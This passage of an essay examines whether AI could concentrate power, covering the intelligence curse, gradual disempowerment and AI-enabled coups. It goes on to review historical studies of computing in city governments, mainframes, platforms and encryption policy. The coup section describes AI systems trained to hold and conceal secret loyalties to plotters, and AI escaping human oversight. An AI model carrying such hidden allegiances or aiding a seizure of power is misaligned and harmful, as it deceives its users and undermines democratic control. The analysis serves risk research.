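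Norway is a harder case for Drago and Laine. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and had been since 1905. Its government put the proceeds into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They conclude that good institutions can break the curse, but that few countries have them. A reader's comment on the version of *the intelligence curse an essay series* posted on the forum LessWrong objects that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. The objection weakens both the reassurance drawn from Norway and the warning drawn from the Congo.

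Norway's fund also suggests that people could rely on what they own once nobody pays for their work. But capital is far more unequally distributed than labour, as *The value of moral diversity* points out. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most people can work, while many own almost nothing. A government could give every citizen shares in AI companies, but a share is a legal claim that its holder depends on the government to enforce. Norwegians control their fund through elections, so the security of their ownership depends on their votes.

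### Gradual disempowerment

The governments and companies that collect the income from AI profit from the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could leave even them without control, without anyone seizing power.

They argue that the economy, the state and culture mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The three systems also need human labour and thought to run, which limits how far they can depart from what people want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. The American economy therefore consists largely of people making things for one another.

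Competition could gradually reduce rulers' and owners' need for other people, through decisions that are each sensible on their own. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments undercuts a rival that waits for human approval. A government that automates its defences gains an advantage over one that does not. Employment rules add to the pressure to automate, since an employer must pay social contributions and meet safety standards for a human worker but has few such obligations for software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate.

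Something similar could happen in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out, because it needed living people to spread it. If AI systems produced and passed on ideas among themselves, an ideology could do much more harm to people and still survive.

Using one system to repair another, such as the state to repair the economy, may make things worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food again, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so economic leverage shifts from them to the government.

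Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of control over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. In either case, rulers and owners could lose power along with everyone else.

It is less clear why the owners of all these AI systems would accept this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each system could follow its instructions while the combined result drifted away from what anyone wanted, because the activity would be too fast and complex for people to oversee. An owner who slowed down to regain control would lose business to one who did not. But legislation has solved this kind of problem before, as when it stopped all factory owners at once from competing by employing children.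 Their argument therefore also depends on people failing to agree on limits in time, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, for example by causing unrest or by destroying the consumer spending that pays for new data centres.

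Votes are the most obvious form of leverage that does not depend on having a job. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a handful of people could control the decisions that matter by shaping what everyone else sees and believes. This would require AI persuasion to work on a very large scale, and whether it can is a question for experiments rather than theory.

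### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report. Davidson explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

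Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and they want to end up on the winning side, so a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to succeed. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes true. A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that opposes it if the members of the majority do not know they agree with one another.

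Plotters still depend on other people after they take power. In Ghana, discontent with military rule became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back. A leader attempting an executive coup also needs many helpers and must persuade them with a plausible ideology. AI could replace the people needed in both cases, and the report identifies three conditions that would make this dangerous.

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems obey one person instead of the law or an institution. Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and would be very reluctant to help a president break the law. If robots replaced them, current law might allow the government to program the robots to follow the president's orders.

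A *secret loyalty* is an allegiance that someone has trained a system to hold and conceal. Plotters could succeed with only 10 percent of military systems secretly loyal to them if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

*Exclusive access* means the plotters have much more capable AI than their opponents and can use it to plan. Davidson is unsure whether this would be enough by itself. He thinks the plotters would most likely use its advice to get loyal systems installed.

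The size of the advantage from exclusive access depends on how fast AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that under super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small lead becomes proportionally larger. If economies double every four years, a country one year ahead of another on the same path has an economy about 19 percent larger. Once the doubling time has fallen to six months, a one-year lead makes its economy four times as large. The essay also suggests that a group outside government might build an automated army from scratch, so it would not need to win over an existing one.

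*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian rulers less secure. Criminal law works partly by threatening people with punishment, which may not deter a machine. Outsiders can hack AI agents, which also lack the loyalty and sense of honour that strong states cultivate in their servants. Citizens whom AI has put out of work would have free time and a grievance. These are good reasons for a ruler to hesitate, but they protect the public only if the ruler believes them. Davidson points out that a president who wrongly believed the AI was loyal could still carry out a coup, and might then lose power to the AI.

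AI could also help people resist a seizure of power. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, reports that Hadshar is hopeful about AI tools that help people make sense of events, and about giving several branches of government access to the best systems. In Singh's account, tools that help people understand events could matter a great deal, because a coup by a minority depends on its opponents not knowing how many of them there are. A legislature with its own advanced AI could also check the systems the executive had installed. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict protests and stop them before they start, so citizens would gain only if their tools worked faster or reached more people than the government's.

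### What each argument has to assume

The three arguments share the premise that AI can replace people whose cooperation those in power now need. They differ in which people AI would replace and in what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

| Argument | Work that AI must take over | Whom AI must obey | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence curse | Most paid work, and enough policing to contain a revolt | The companies and governments that own it | Votes and shared ownership fail to make up for lost wages and taxes |
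| Gradual disempowerment | Most roles in business, government and culture | Possibly its immediate users, though nobody controls the overall result | Competition punishes those who hold back, and people do not agree on limits in time |
| AI-enabled coup | The work of soldiers and officials who might refuse, or the planning needed to get around them | One person or a small group, at least until they have won | Courts, rivals and other AI systems fail to stop the plotters |

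A coup requires the least automation. It could succeed while most people still had jobs, because it depends on a fairly small number of people who carry weapons or run essential offices. The intelligence curse requires far more automation, and the LessWrong commenter finds it implausible because AI progress would have to stop when AI could do every job but was not yet dangerous to its owners. Drago and Laine could answer that incentives will shift well before AI can do every job. That is plausible, but a government that still got half its revenue from taxing wages would have good reason to keep its workers healthy and skilled.

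Carvalho notes that how far the economy concentrates in a few AI companies depends on how hard it is for others to catch up, but that whether capital still needs labour does not. Ten companies with equally good AI could compete fiercely and still have no use for workers. Open-weight models would not restore workers' leverage either, though they would make exclusive access to AI harder to maintain.

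### Companies and governments as contenders

By default, a company that develops a frontier model can use it before anyone else. In the AXRP interview, Davidson observes that a president would have to intervene heavily in development to get the same exclusive access. But the company would find it harder than a president to make AI systems loyal to its leader, because no army would knowingly accept robots that obeyed a chief executive. The company would have to hide the loyalty from its customers and most of its own staff. If anyone kept a copy of the weights, a better test might expose the company years after it had sold the system.

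Davidson sees further obstacles in the way armies work. They are likely to use hundreds of specialised systems instead of one general model, and they already check their supply chains for foreign spies. A company that doubted its control over its AI would also have reason not to push it into the armed forces. A president faces fewer of these problems because a president can install loyal systems openly, claim legal authority for each step and defeat opponents along the way.

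Governments also have far more force than companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first organisation to build AGI gained an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. It judges a private company the developer least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government can monitor it, threaten it and take it over. Companies are also much smaller than the largest countries. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter.

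This protection works only if officials understand what the company has and act before it can resist. They might need the company's help to evaluate its system. If the government runs the project itself, no domestic power is strong enough to restrain it. Forethought suggests that other countries could still do so by threatening war or withholding components for making chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain in this way, though its members could check one another.

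The two routes could also merge, since a company has the models and a government has the force and legal authority. Carvalho describes how this might happen without anyone plotting it. Governments that fear foreign rivals and want economic growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use the advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. They then become so important to national security that the state absorbs them into public-private partnerships. Such a partnership could halt a whole country's economy by refusing to supply the AI it runs on. The owners of the AI would then have the kind of leverage that workers had through strikes before AI replaced them.

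Forethought expects that a government would step in if a private project came close to AGI, but that the resulting arrangement would be hasty and exclude other countries. Foreign governments have reasons to object. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) observes that whichever company has the most capable model currently decides who may use it. The post argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it needs an American company's permission to defend its digital infrastructure.

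A government takeover could make a company's power more accountable or more dangerous. If courts and the legislature still work, public control gives citizens a say they lacked as customers. If a leader is already dismantling those checks, a takeover gives that leader exclusive access to the company's AI. Forethought favours public control, with conditions. If the first AGI project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run it under a temporary agreement that members would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. It does not claim that this would be the best plan overall.

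In *All Watched Over*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is wary of centralising power even for a good purpose. He accepts that power may concentrate by default as AI systems become larger and more expensive. But he regards its distribution as a choice, because legislators, institutions and the public can accept some loss of efficiency or safety in return for autonomy. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence," he writes, and he applies this to governments, safety-minded companies and AI itself. He doubts that centralising power can lead to a decentralised future, and draws a comparison with violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

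Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that competition narrows this choice, since whoever gives up efficiency may lose to someone who does not. Barak's position therefore needs rules that bind all competitors. However, the dependence argument supports him on timing. A coalition that still needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers has a practical reason to keep a promise to share power later. If it no longer needs them when the agreement expires, they will have to rely on the goodwill of its members or on disagreements between those members.

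## Field studies of computers in city halls and companies

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would recentralise management. Large American companies were then coping with growth by passing decisions down the hierarchy and hiring many middle managers. Leavitt and Whisler expected top executives to take back the decisions they had delegated, and companies to need far fewer middle managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example of a headquarters that uses AI to learn what its café managers know is a recent version of the same idea.

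Other writers expected the opposite. *IT in the 1990s* lists a 1961 article by J. F. Burlingame, in the same magazine, among the early writings on decentralisation. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, found a full range of arguments and much speculation. To learn more, researchers had to visit organisations that used computers and find out whose influence had grown.

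### Studying American city halls

One of the first large efforts of this kind began at the University of California, Irvine, in the early 1970s. *Rob Kling and the Irvine School* (King, 2004) describes its unusual mix of founders. Kenneth Kraemer had trained as an architect and city planner, James Danziger as a political scientist and Rob Kling as a computer scientist. With money from the US National Science Foundation, they and their colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 computer users and sent investigators into city halls. The project ran for more than 15 years.

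American cities were a good test because they installed similar software but had different people in charge. In a council-manager city, the elected council hires a professional manager to run the administration, while in a strong-mayor city an elected mayor runs it. If computers inherently favoured one kind of official, that official should have gained power in both kinds of city.

An early case showed that installing a central system does not guarantee central control. In 1974 Kling visited Chattanooga, Tennessee, which had a much-praised system for tracking welfare clients across many public and charitable agencies. The system worked as designed, but social workers seldom used it. Sharing cases would have reduced some of the agencies' independence, which they could keep simply by ignoring the system.

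### What chief executives believed

In *Technology and Urban Management*, Dutton and Kraemer (1977) tested something close to Leavitt and Whisler's prediction. In 1975 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives and computing managers of all 403 American cities with at least 50,000 people and all 310 counties with at least 100,000. About 80 percent of the cities and 70 percent of the counties replied. Among the chief executives, 43 percent often or very often received computer-generated reports from their departments, and 56 percent had staff who often or very often used such information in their own reports. Local legislators received much less of this information.

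Where top management used this information more, chief executives were more likely to believe that computers had improved their decisions and tightened their control over subordinates. Enthusiasm for computers explained part of this, but both links remained after the researchers controlled for it. How much computing a government did made no difference to these beliefs. The information that helped was often simple. In one city, a list of employees ranked by salary showed that police officers held most of the top places, which alerted managers to a pay problem.

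The survey gives Leavitt and Whisler only weak support. A chief executive who feels more in control may be mistaken, and the survey did not ask subordinates. Dutton and Kraemer describe the shift of power to top management as "indirectly supported". They also found that top managers' attitudes to computing best predicted how much those managers used computer-generated information, although all the factors examined together explained little of the variation.

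### Who gained influence in 42 cities

Two years later the same researchers published a more direct test. *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) drew on visits to 42 cities in 1976, averaging three person-weeks of fieldwork per city. Investigators interviewed officials, searched archives and wrote a history of computing in each city. They then recorded whether computing had increased, decreased or not affected each kind of official's influence. Each city normally had two investigators, who went back to the case history when they disagreed.

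The researchers compared five hypotheses about who would benefit.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain influence | What the 42 cities showed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Top managers, who can supervise subordinates and back their recommendations with data | Managers gained in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic politics | Planners and analysts, who understand the technology | Planners gained in about 27% of cities |
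| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils, who have formal authority over the administration | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| Pluralistic politics | All of these officials, because all of them influence computing decisions | Every kind gained in some cities, but largely independently of the others |
| Reinforcement politics | Whoever already dominates the city government | Mayors tended to gain in strong-mayor cities, managers in council-manager cities |

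Computing had changed at least one official's influence in about 80 percent of the cities, but the changes were mostly small because officials did not use the systems enough to cause large ones. Planners, managers, mayors and councils could all consult data banks about the city's population and economy, but each group routinely did so in only about 10 percent of cities.

Gains were spread over several kinds of official, which seemed to favour the pluralistic hypothesis, but the same totals could arise if the mayor gained in some cities and the manager in others. Kraemer and Dutton checked whether officials gained together, and found that one official's gain did not make another's more likely. They then compared the gains with each city's form of government and size. Mayors and managers tended to gain where they were already in charge. In large cities, where departments had more autonomy,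 influence moved away from the top manager towards planners and departments. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that the results best fitted reinforcement politics, the hypothesis that computing tends to strengthen whoever already dominates the organisation that adopts it.

That conclusion rests on a small sample, in which 27 percent is about 11 cities. The investigators knew who ran each city when they judged who had gained influence, which may have biased them. They visited each city once, so they had to reconstruct earlier influence from people's memories.

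Kraemer and Dutton define a power shift as one person gaining effectiveness in decision-making at another's expense, yet they found officials who had gained in 54 percent of cities and officials who had lost in only 27 percent. The gap may exist because people notice their gains more readily than their losses, or because some of the losers were people the investigators did not rate, such as junior staff and residents.

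City council members were the only officials who lost influence more often than they gained it. Kraemer and Dutton attribute the advantage of planners and managers over elected officials to earlier reforms that had strengthened professional administrators. If so, councils lost influence because they were already weak. But councils represent residents, so a technology that only reinforces the existing order inside city halls could still reduce voters' control over city government.

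### What governments chose to computerise

*The Political Character of Computing Developments* (Kling and Kraemer, 1981) used data on the software of more than 700 city and county governments to compare two views of why governments buy computers. The first, managerial rationalism, predicts that governments will use computers to serve residents directly and give them more choices. The second, reinforcement politics, predicts that governments will use computers for routine administration, established services, and control over staff and recipients of public services.

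Kraemer and Kling (1985) give the full results in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*. They listed 264 applications that at least one local government had used, and classified each by whether it served residents or the administration and by how much control it gave over them. They used the list as a baseline because a government that picked applications at random would end up with roughly the same mix.

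| Kind of application | Example | Share of the list of 264 | Share of what governments had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service to residents, high control | Police warrant files | 20% | 20% |
| Service to residents, low control | Dispatching fire engines | 19% | 12% |
| Administration, high control over staff | Monitoring departments' spending | 21% | 17% |
| Administration, low control | Payroll | 40% | 51% |

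Governments had fewer applications that simply served residents and more that did routine paperwork. About 60 percent of the applications for residents gave the government a high degree of control over residents, compared with about half on the full list. Kraemer and Kling conclude that computing served administrative efficiency and the choices of top administrators more than the choices of citizens.

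The figures support the point about efficiency better than the point about control. Governments did not have a larger share of high-control applications than the baseline, for either residents or staff, but they lacked low-control services. The baseline also isn't neutral, because the list contains only applications that some government had already wanted. Kraemer and Kling gave every application equal weight, so a small index of police warrants counted as much as a payroll system for thousands of employees.

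The mix of applications differed somewhat depending on who ran the computers. Low-control services made up 7.6 percent of applications in the 142 cities where the finance department housed the computing facility, compared with 10.3 percent in the 59 cities with an independent facility. Kraemer and Kling also describe how cities used federal money in the late 1960s and early 1970s to build planning data banks and social-service referral systems. When the money ended, local governments dropped these systems but kept investing in finance and police systems. The social-service systems could disappear without anyone opposing them, because officials spent their limited staff time on what they already cared about.

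Danziger, William Dutton, Kling and Kraemer brought the project's findings together in a 1982 book, *Computers and Politics*, and called computing a "conservative technology". They proposed giving the public more say in local governments' computing decisions. If control over the technology determines who benefits, as they argued, wider control should spread the benefits.

### Centralisation, decentralisation or neither

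When George and King published *Examining the Computing and Centralization Debate* in 1991, people had been arguing about Leavitt and Whisler's prediction for more than thirty years and had taken four main positions. Some held that computers centralise decisions, because they gather information for top managers and take over routine choices. Others held that computers decentralise decisions, especially after small, cheap machines gave lower-level managers the same information. Sceptics thought computers had little effect on power, since decision-makers could easily ignore a printout. The Irvine researchers thought the effect depended on who was already in control.

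Kraemer and Dedrick (1997), in *Computing and Public Organizations*, cite George and King's work for the conclusion that computing by itself neither centralises nor decentralises. The setting matters much more than the technology, which can support either centralisation or decentralisation and usually reinforces existing tendencies. Much of this evidence comes from a few researchers. Kraemer and King both worked on the Irvine project, and Kraemer and Dedrick observe that the same small group did much of the research on public-sector computing between 1976 and 1986.

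Kraemer and Dedrick describe a study by Pinsonneault and Kraemer in which computing's effect on middle managers depended on who controlled both the organisation and its computing. Senior managers who controlled both tended to replace middle managers with computers. Where control of both was dispersed, middle managers used computers to make themselves more valuable, and their numbers held steady or grew. Cuts to middle management usually also required an outside shock, such as a large loss of revenue.

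This may explain why Leavitt and Whisler seemed wrong for so long and then partly right. According to *Middle Management Downsizing*, nearly all of America's thousand largest companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and many people blamed information technology, although earlier research had indicated that it increased the number of middle managers. If Pinsonneault and Kraemer are right, computers made it possible for executives to cut these jobs, and they did so because revenue was falling.

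The equipment itself sometimes favours centralized or decentralized control. Kraemer and King (1986), in *Centralization, Decentralization, and the Role of Information Technology in Managing the Metropolis*, maintain that technology only makes changes possible, but their history of policing suggests a stronger effect. Police chiefs could choose whether to buy early two-way radios, but the radios needed a central base station, so information from patrol cars flowed through headquarters and commanders could redirect officers during a shift. Computer-aided dispatch later let some cities combine police, fire and ambulance control rooms that had been separate for years.

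Kraemer and Dedrick also report evidence of outsiders gaining influence. It comes from a 1988 study by Innes of environmental impact assessments and community development grants, for which American agencies had to collect data. The agencies seldom used the data directly in their decisions, but it helped new participants draw attention to problems, which made planning more democratic. The requirement to collect the data probably mattered more than the computers that stored it. Kraemer and Dedrick treat the study as a challenge to the reinforcement finding, at least where outsiders can access an organisation's data.

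### Reinforcement or amplification

In *Real-Time Politics* (2002), a paper on the internet and politics, Philip Agre accepts much of the Irvine account but thinks it describes change too coarsely. Agre, who worked on information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, contrasts his own amplification model with the reinforcement model, which predicts that a new technology will leave the basic distribution of power intact. In the amplification model, institutions such as parties, courts and newspapers already give people goals and ways of pursuing them, and people use a new technology to do more of what they were already trying to do. Since many of these efforts conflict, amplifying all of them can upset an existing balance.

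Agre's example of American elections shows why the result is hard to predict. Cheaper and better research on public opinion helps each candidate find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But it also helps the party in control of a state draw electoral districts that it is sure to win. According to Agre, the second effect had far outweighed the first in elections to Congress, and few districts were seriously competitive. Candidates and parties were using the technology for things they already did, but voters in most districts were left with less influence over who won.

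The two models often predict the same thing. If a mayor already dominates a city and technology amplifies everyone's efforts about equally, the mayor probably stays on top. The models differ when a weaker group has a strong motive and until now has lacked only an easy means of communication or analysis. Under Agre's model, that group can overturn the existing order, while the reinforcement model predicts that it will fail.

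Amplification seems to describe how change happens better than reinforcement does, but it is a poor basis for prediction, because whatever the outcome, someone can find a force afterwards that the technology must have amplified. Agre concedes that people use the internet in too many ways for anyone to add up the effects. The reinforcement finding is cruder, but an observation could contradict it.

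### What the finding predicts for AI

If the reinforcement finding holds for AI, the gains inside an organisation will go to whoever already controlled its budget and technology. A strong mayor who buys AI would gain more control over the departments, while an independent police department that buys its own would become harder for the mayor to supervise. Across many organisations, no single kind of official would consistently gain power. The finding still implies some concentration, because Kraemer and Dutton expected computing to increase existing inequalities of influence.

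Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model implies instead that if AI makes local knowledge transferable and lets headquarters process more of it, headquarters should tend to gain influence, even where local managers used to decide for themselves. Researchers could test the two predictions by measuring influence before an organisation adopts AI and again several years later. They should ask subordinates as well as executives, and record whose proposals won and whom superiors overruled.

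The reinforcement finding would be wrong for AI if headquarters regularly gained influence in decentralised organisations as well as centralised ones, or if people with little control over the technology budget regularly gained influence relative to those above them, for instance by using chatbots they had paid for themselves. City councils would be a good test, because in the 1976 fieldwork they lost influence four times as often as they gained it. It would be hard to reconcile with reinforcement if councils in strong-mayor cities began to gain influence more often than they lost it because AI let a few members of staff check the mayor's entire budget. One such city would prove little, since the Irvine researchers found tendencies with exceptions.

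Applying the finding to whole societies, rather than organisations, is riskier. Kraemer and Dutton studied relations among officials, and they say their work offers only hints about how computing changes a government's influence over the public. They cite a 1977 study of the Soviet Union by Erik Hoffman, who concluded that computers would serve the Communist Party's existing values and goals without changing the system. His conclusion is consistent with reinforcement on a national scale, but a forecast about one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

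The software of the 1970s also only produced lists and reports, which a person had to read and act on. This helps explain why the shifts in influence were small, and it gave people like Chattanooga's social workers an easy way to resist. A city with AI agents that could interview applicants, decide claims and arrange payments might not need the agencies' cooperation. Whoever controlled the AI agents could then gain much more influence than any mayor or manager did in 1976.

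Most of the cities that Kraemer and Kling describe also ran their own computing facilities, so the struggle over computers took place largely inside city hall. A city that rents access to a frontier model depends on a company that can change the model, raise the price or end the service. The reinforcement finding is about the people who dominate the organisation adopting a technology, so it can't be used to judge how much power they would lose to the supplier.

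## From mainframes to personal computers to platforms: does the history carry over?

In the cities that the Irvine researchers studied, a planning or police department often had to share a computer that another department controlled. Ten years later, it could buy several small computers out of its ordinary budget. Twenty years after that, it might keep its files on machines belonging to a company in another state. Forecasters can therefore find support in this history for almost any view of AI, but it is a guide only where the causes of each change also apply to AI.

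### Why departments shared one machine

In the 1950s and 1960s, computing meant mainframes, which filled a room and cost far more than most departments could spend. Managers who wanted departments to share a mainframe could cite Grosch's law, which the American computer scientist Herbert Grosch published in 1953. It held that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, or performance = constant × price² in the dictionary entry *Grosch's law*.

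Suppose ten departments have $100,000 each, and $100,000 buys one unit of computing power. Under Grosch's law, a machine's power rises with the square of its cost, so if the departments pool their money, they can buy a machine a hundred times as powerful, and each gets ten units instead of one. More generally, if power rises with cost raised to an exponent *e*, pooling *n* equal budgets multiplies each department's share by *n*ᵉ⁻¹. If *e* is 1, a department gets as much computing power from its own machine as from its share of a pooled one.

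The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's illustration of his law. A multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big machine did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The big machine was 100 times cheaper per multiplication, so by Grosch's law it should have been 10,000 times as fast. That implies a clerk at the desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour, which is at least plausible.

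The law fitted the early data loosely. Kenneth Knight's study of computers from 1944 to 1967 produced an exponent close to Grosch's, but only because Knight fitted a single model to all the years; The Shape of Code found that the exponents for individual years are not close to Grosch's. Grosch admits in *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a Computerwoche column from about the mid-1970s, that some of the costs he first plotted were guesses. He also says the industry used the law to set prices, which made it partly self-fulfilling. Some of the economic case for sharing computers therefore resulted from how sellers set their prices.

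Sharing a computer gave power to whoever ran it. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, recounts that the finance department usually got the first computer, because payroll and accounts were easy to program. Other departments then had to follow finance's rules, and their jobs had lower priority. Finance could also impose new reporting requirements and say the computer made them necessary.

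### How computing left the computer room

Minicomputers, which spread through offices in the 1970s, did somewhat less than a mainframe at a much lower price. Departments could also buy them in pieces, each cheap enough for a fairly junior manager to approve. According to King, a complete small system with a hard disk, terminal and printer cost less than $6,000 by 1980. He describes a company that was debating whether to spend $300,000 on its data-processing centre. It discovered that its other departments had spent more than $1 million on small computers in the previous twelve months, without the centre's knowledge.

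d'Oliveira (1977), in *An Analysis of Computer Decentralization*, examined about forty decisions of this kind. She suspected that many organisations had long contained strong pressure to decentralise, which high prices and technical limits had held back. An insurer's actuaries, for example, had been turning down research jobs that would take too much time on a shared system. Once they had a minicomputer, they could let it run for four or five hours.

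The economic case for sharing weakened too. In 1985, *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law held among computers of similar size and power, but not across size classes. A reply the next year, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. *Economies of scale in computing* then concluded that there were no economies of scale, meaning that computing power rose only in proportion to cost (an exponent of 1).

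Grosch objected that the buyer of a cheap processor also needs disks, printers and software to have a working system. He had a point, as one of King's examples shows. A university's financial administrators left the campus computer centre, bought a minicomputer and hired ten people. Within three years they had two minicomputers, a third on order and a staff of 40. Departments often paid more for independence than they expected, but many still wanted it. King concludes that arguments about efficiency were mostly a cover for a dispute over control.

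For years, most buyers got their programs from the company that made the computer. IBM, which dominated the mainframe business, included software in the price of its hardware until it announced in December 1968 that it would charge for the two separately. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) reports that software grew from about a twentieth of IBM's research and development costs in 1960 to about a third in 1969. It remains unsettled whether IBM acted because of software's growing share of costs or because it feared an antitrust suit. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*, a former head of programming at IBM recalls that people were worried about the Justice Department while a company committee studied software pricing.

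The new policy made it easier for independent companies to sell software, because customers no longer thought of programs as free. A file-management program called Mark IV, priced at $30,000, had 44 buyers in late 1968 and 600 installations by 1973. By 1972, 81 firms were selling software packages to life insurers alone.

Hobbyists developed the personal computer while established companies overlooked it. According to *All Watched Over*, much of the American left in the 1960s hated computers and associated them with the military. A group of Californians who shared those politics but loved the technology wanted machines small and cheap enough for anyone to own, and their movement led to the Apple II. The first personal computer, the Altair, came by mail order in 1975 as a kit of parts. Its owner programmed it with hand switches, and it did nothing useful. The existing software industry, by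 then worth $1 billion a year, took little notice.

Campbell-Kelly argues that the industry's expertise would hardly have helped, because the early machines had so little memory that writing a good program took flair and only about as much technical knowledge as a bright first-year student had. In their spare time, two Harvard business students wrote VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that persuaded many businesses to buy a personal computer. It reportedly cost $500 to launch in 1979. Several thousand firms entered the business between about 1975 and 1981, most of them with two or three people and very little money.

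### How control gathered again

This openness lasted about seven years. By 1983, about 35,000 software products were competing for roughly 200 places on a typical computer shop's shelves. Lotus 1-2-3, the spreadsheet that displaced VisiCalc that year, cost about $1 million to develop and another $2.5 million to launch. Campbell-Kelly knew of no start-up in the following decade that had matched the success of Lotus 1-2-3.

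Microsoft, meanwhile, had won the contract to supply the operating system, the program that all others rely on, for IBM's personal computer. Other manufacturers could copy the computer but could not legally copy its operating system. Microsoft collected between $10 and $50 for each IBM-compatible machine, and these soon made up nine-tenths of the market. Although millions of people now owned computers, one company decided how the software on most of them worked.

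A system like this, on which other people build products, is a platform, and its owner sets the terms for using it. Networks made platforms more powerful. People join a social network mainly because others are already on it, so a rival with better software may still attract few users. Networks also let companies keep customers' programs and files in distant data centres. From 2006 Amazon rented out computers in its data centres by the hour, an arrangement now called cloud computing. A start-up no longer had to buy machines, but it needed an account with a company that owned them.

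The chips that had let departments leave the mainframe also made these data centres possible. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) predicted that by 2010 engineers would be combining ordinary microprocessors into clusters that could handle up to a million independent streams of computation. The Shape of Code attributes the economies of scale in such clusters to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines, which is a different explanation from the one Grosch gave. Cheap components do not guarantee dispersed control, because a large buyer can get them for even less.

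Control over computing also shifted back and forth inside companies. Many brought their computing back under central management in the late 1980s, loosened that control in the early 1990s and tightened it again by the end of the decade. Managers centralized because they wanted data that every office could share and found a few large sites easier to secure than many small ones.

### Encryption and the export rules

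Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Karpathy's *Power to the people* lists cryptography among the technologies that began with governments or armies, then spread to companies and finally to individuals. In the 1990s the American government tried to control that spread. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys.

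By then a programmer in Colorado, Phil Zimmermann, had written a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. Copies reached other countries over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters published the source code as a printed book, which was much harder to treat as a weapon. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the feature that gave the government access to Clipper's keys. Few people wanted the chip. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the export rules.

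Independents had help from software companies, which wanted the export rules gone because foreign rivals could sell stronger products and internet shopping needed secure payments. The mathematics also favoured the weaker side, because each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key, the usual limit for exported software in the early 1990s, has about a trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many, yet a home computer could use one easily. Strong encryption was therefore close to what Orwell had in mind when he wrote about cheap weapons that opponents cannot counter.

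Most uses of AI lack this property. An open-weight model is as hard to recall as Zimmermann's program, but someone with a thousand times more compute can usually do more with the same model. The victory over the export rules also had limits. People later stored their mail and photographs with large companies, often in a form those companies could read, and a government could get them with a court order without having to break any encryption.

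### Parties, candidates and voter files

American political parties went through the same changes on a smaller scale. *Innovations in Information Technology in American Party Politics Since 1960* (Janda, 2013) follows the national committees that run each party between elections. While computers were expensive, the committees could afford them and candidates could not. In 1960 the Democratic committee backed a computer simulation that sorted voters into 480 types and recorded their opinions on 52 issues. The Republican committee bought its own computer in 1977, and by 1984 it was spending about $1 million a year on computer services, which its candidates could use.

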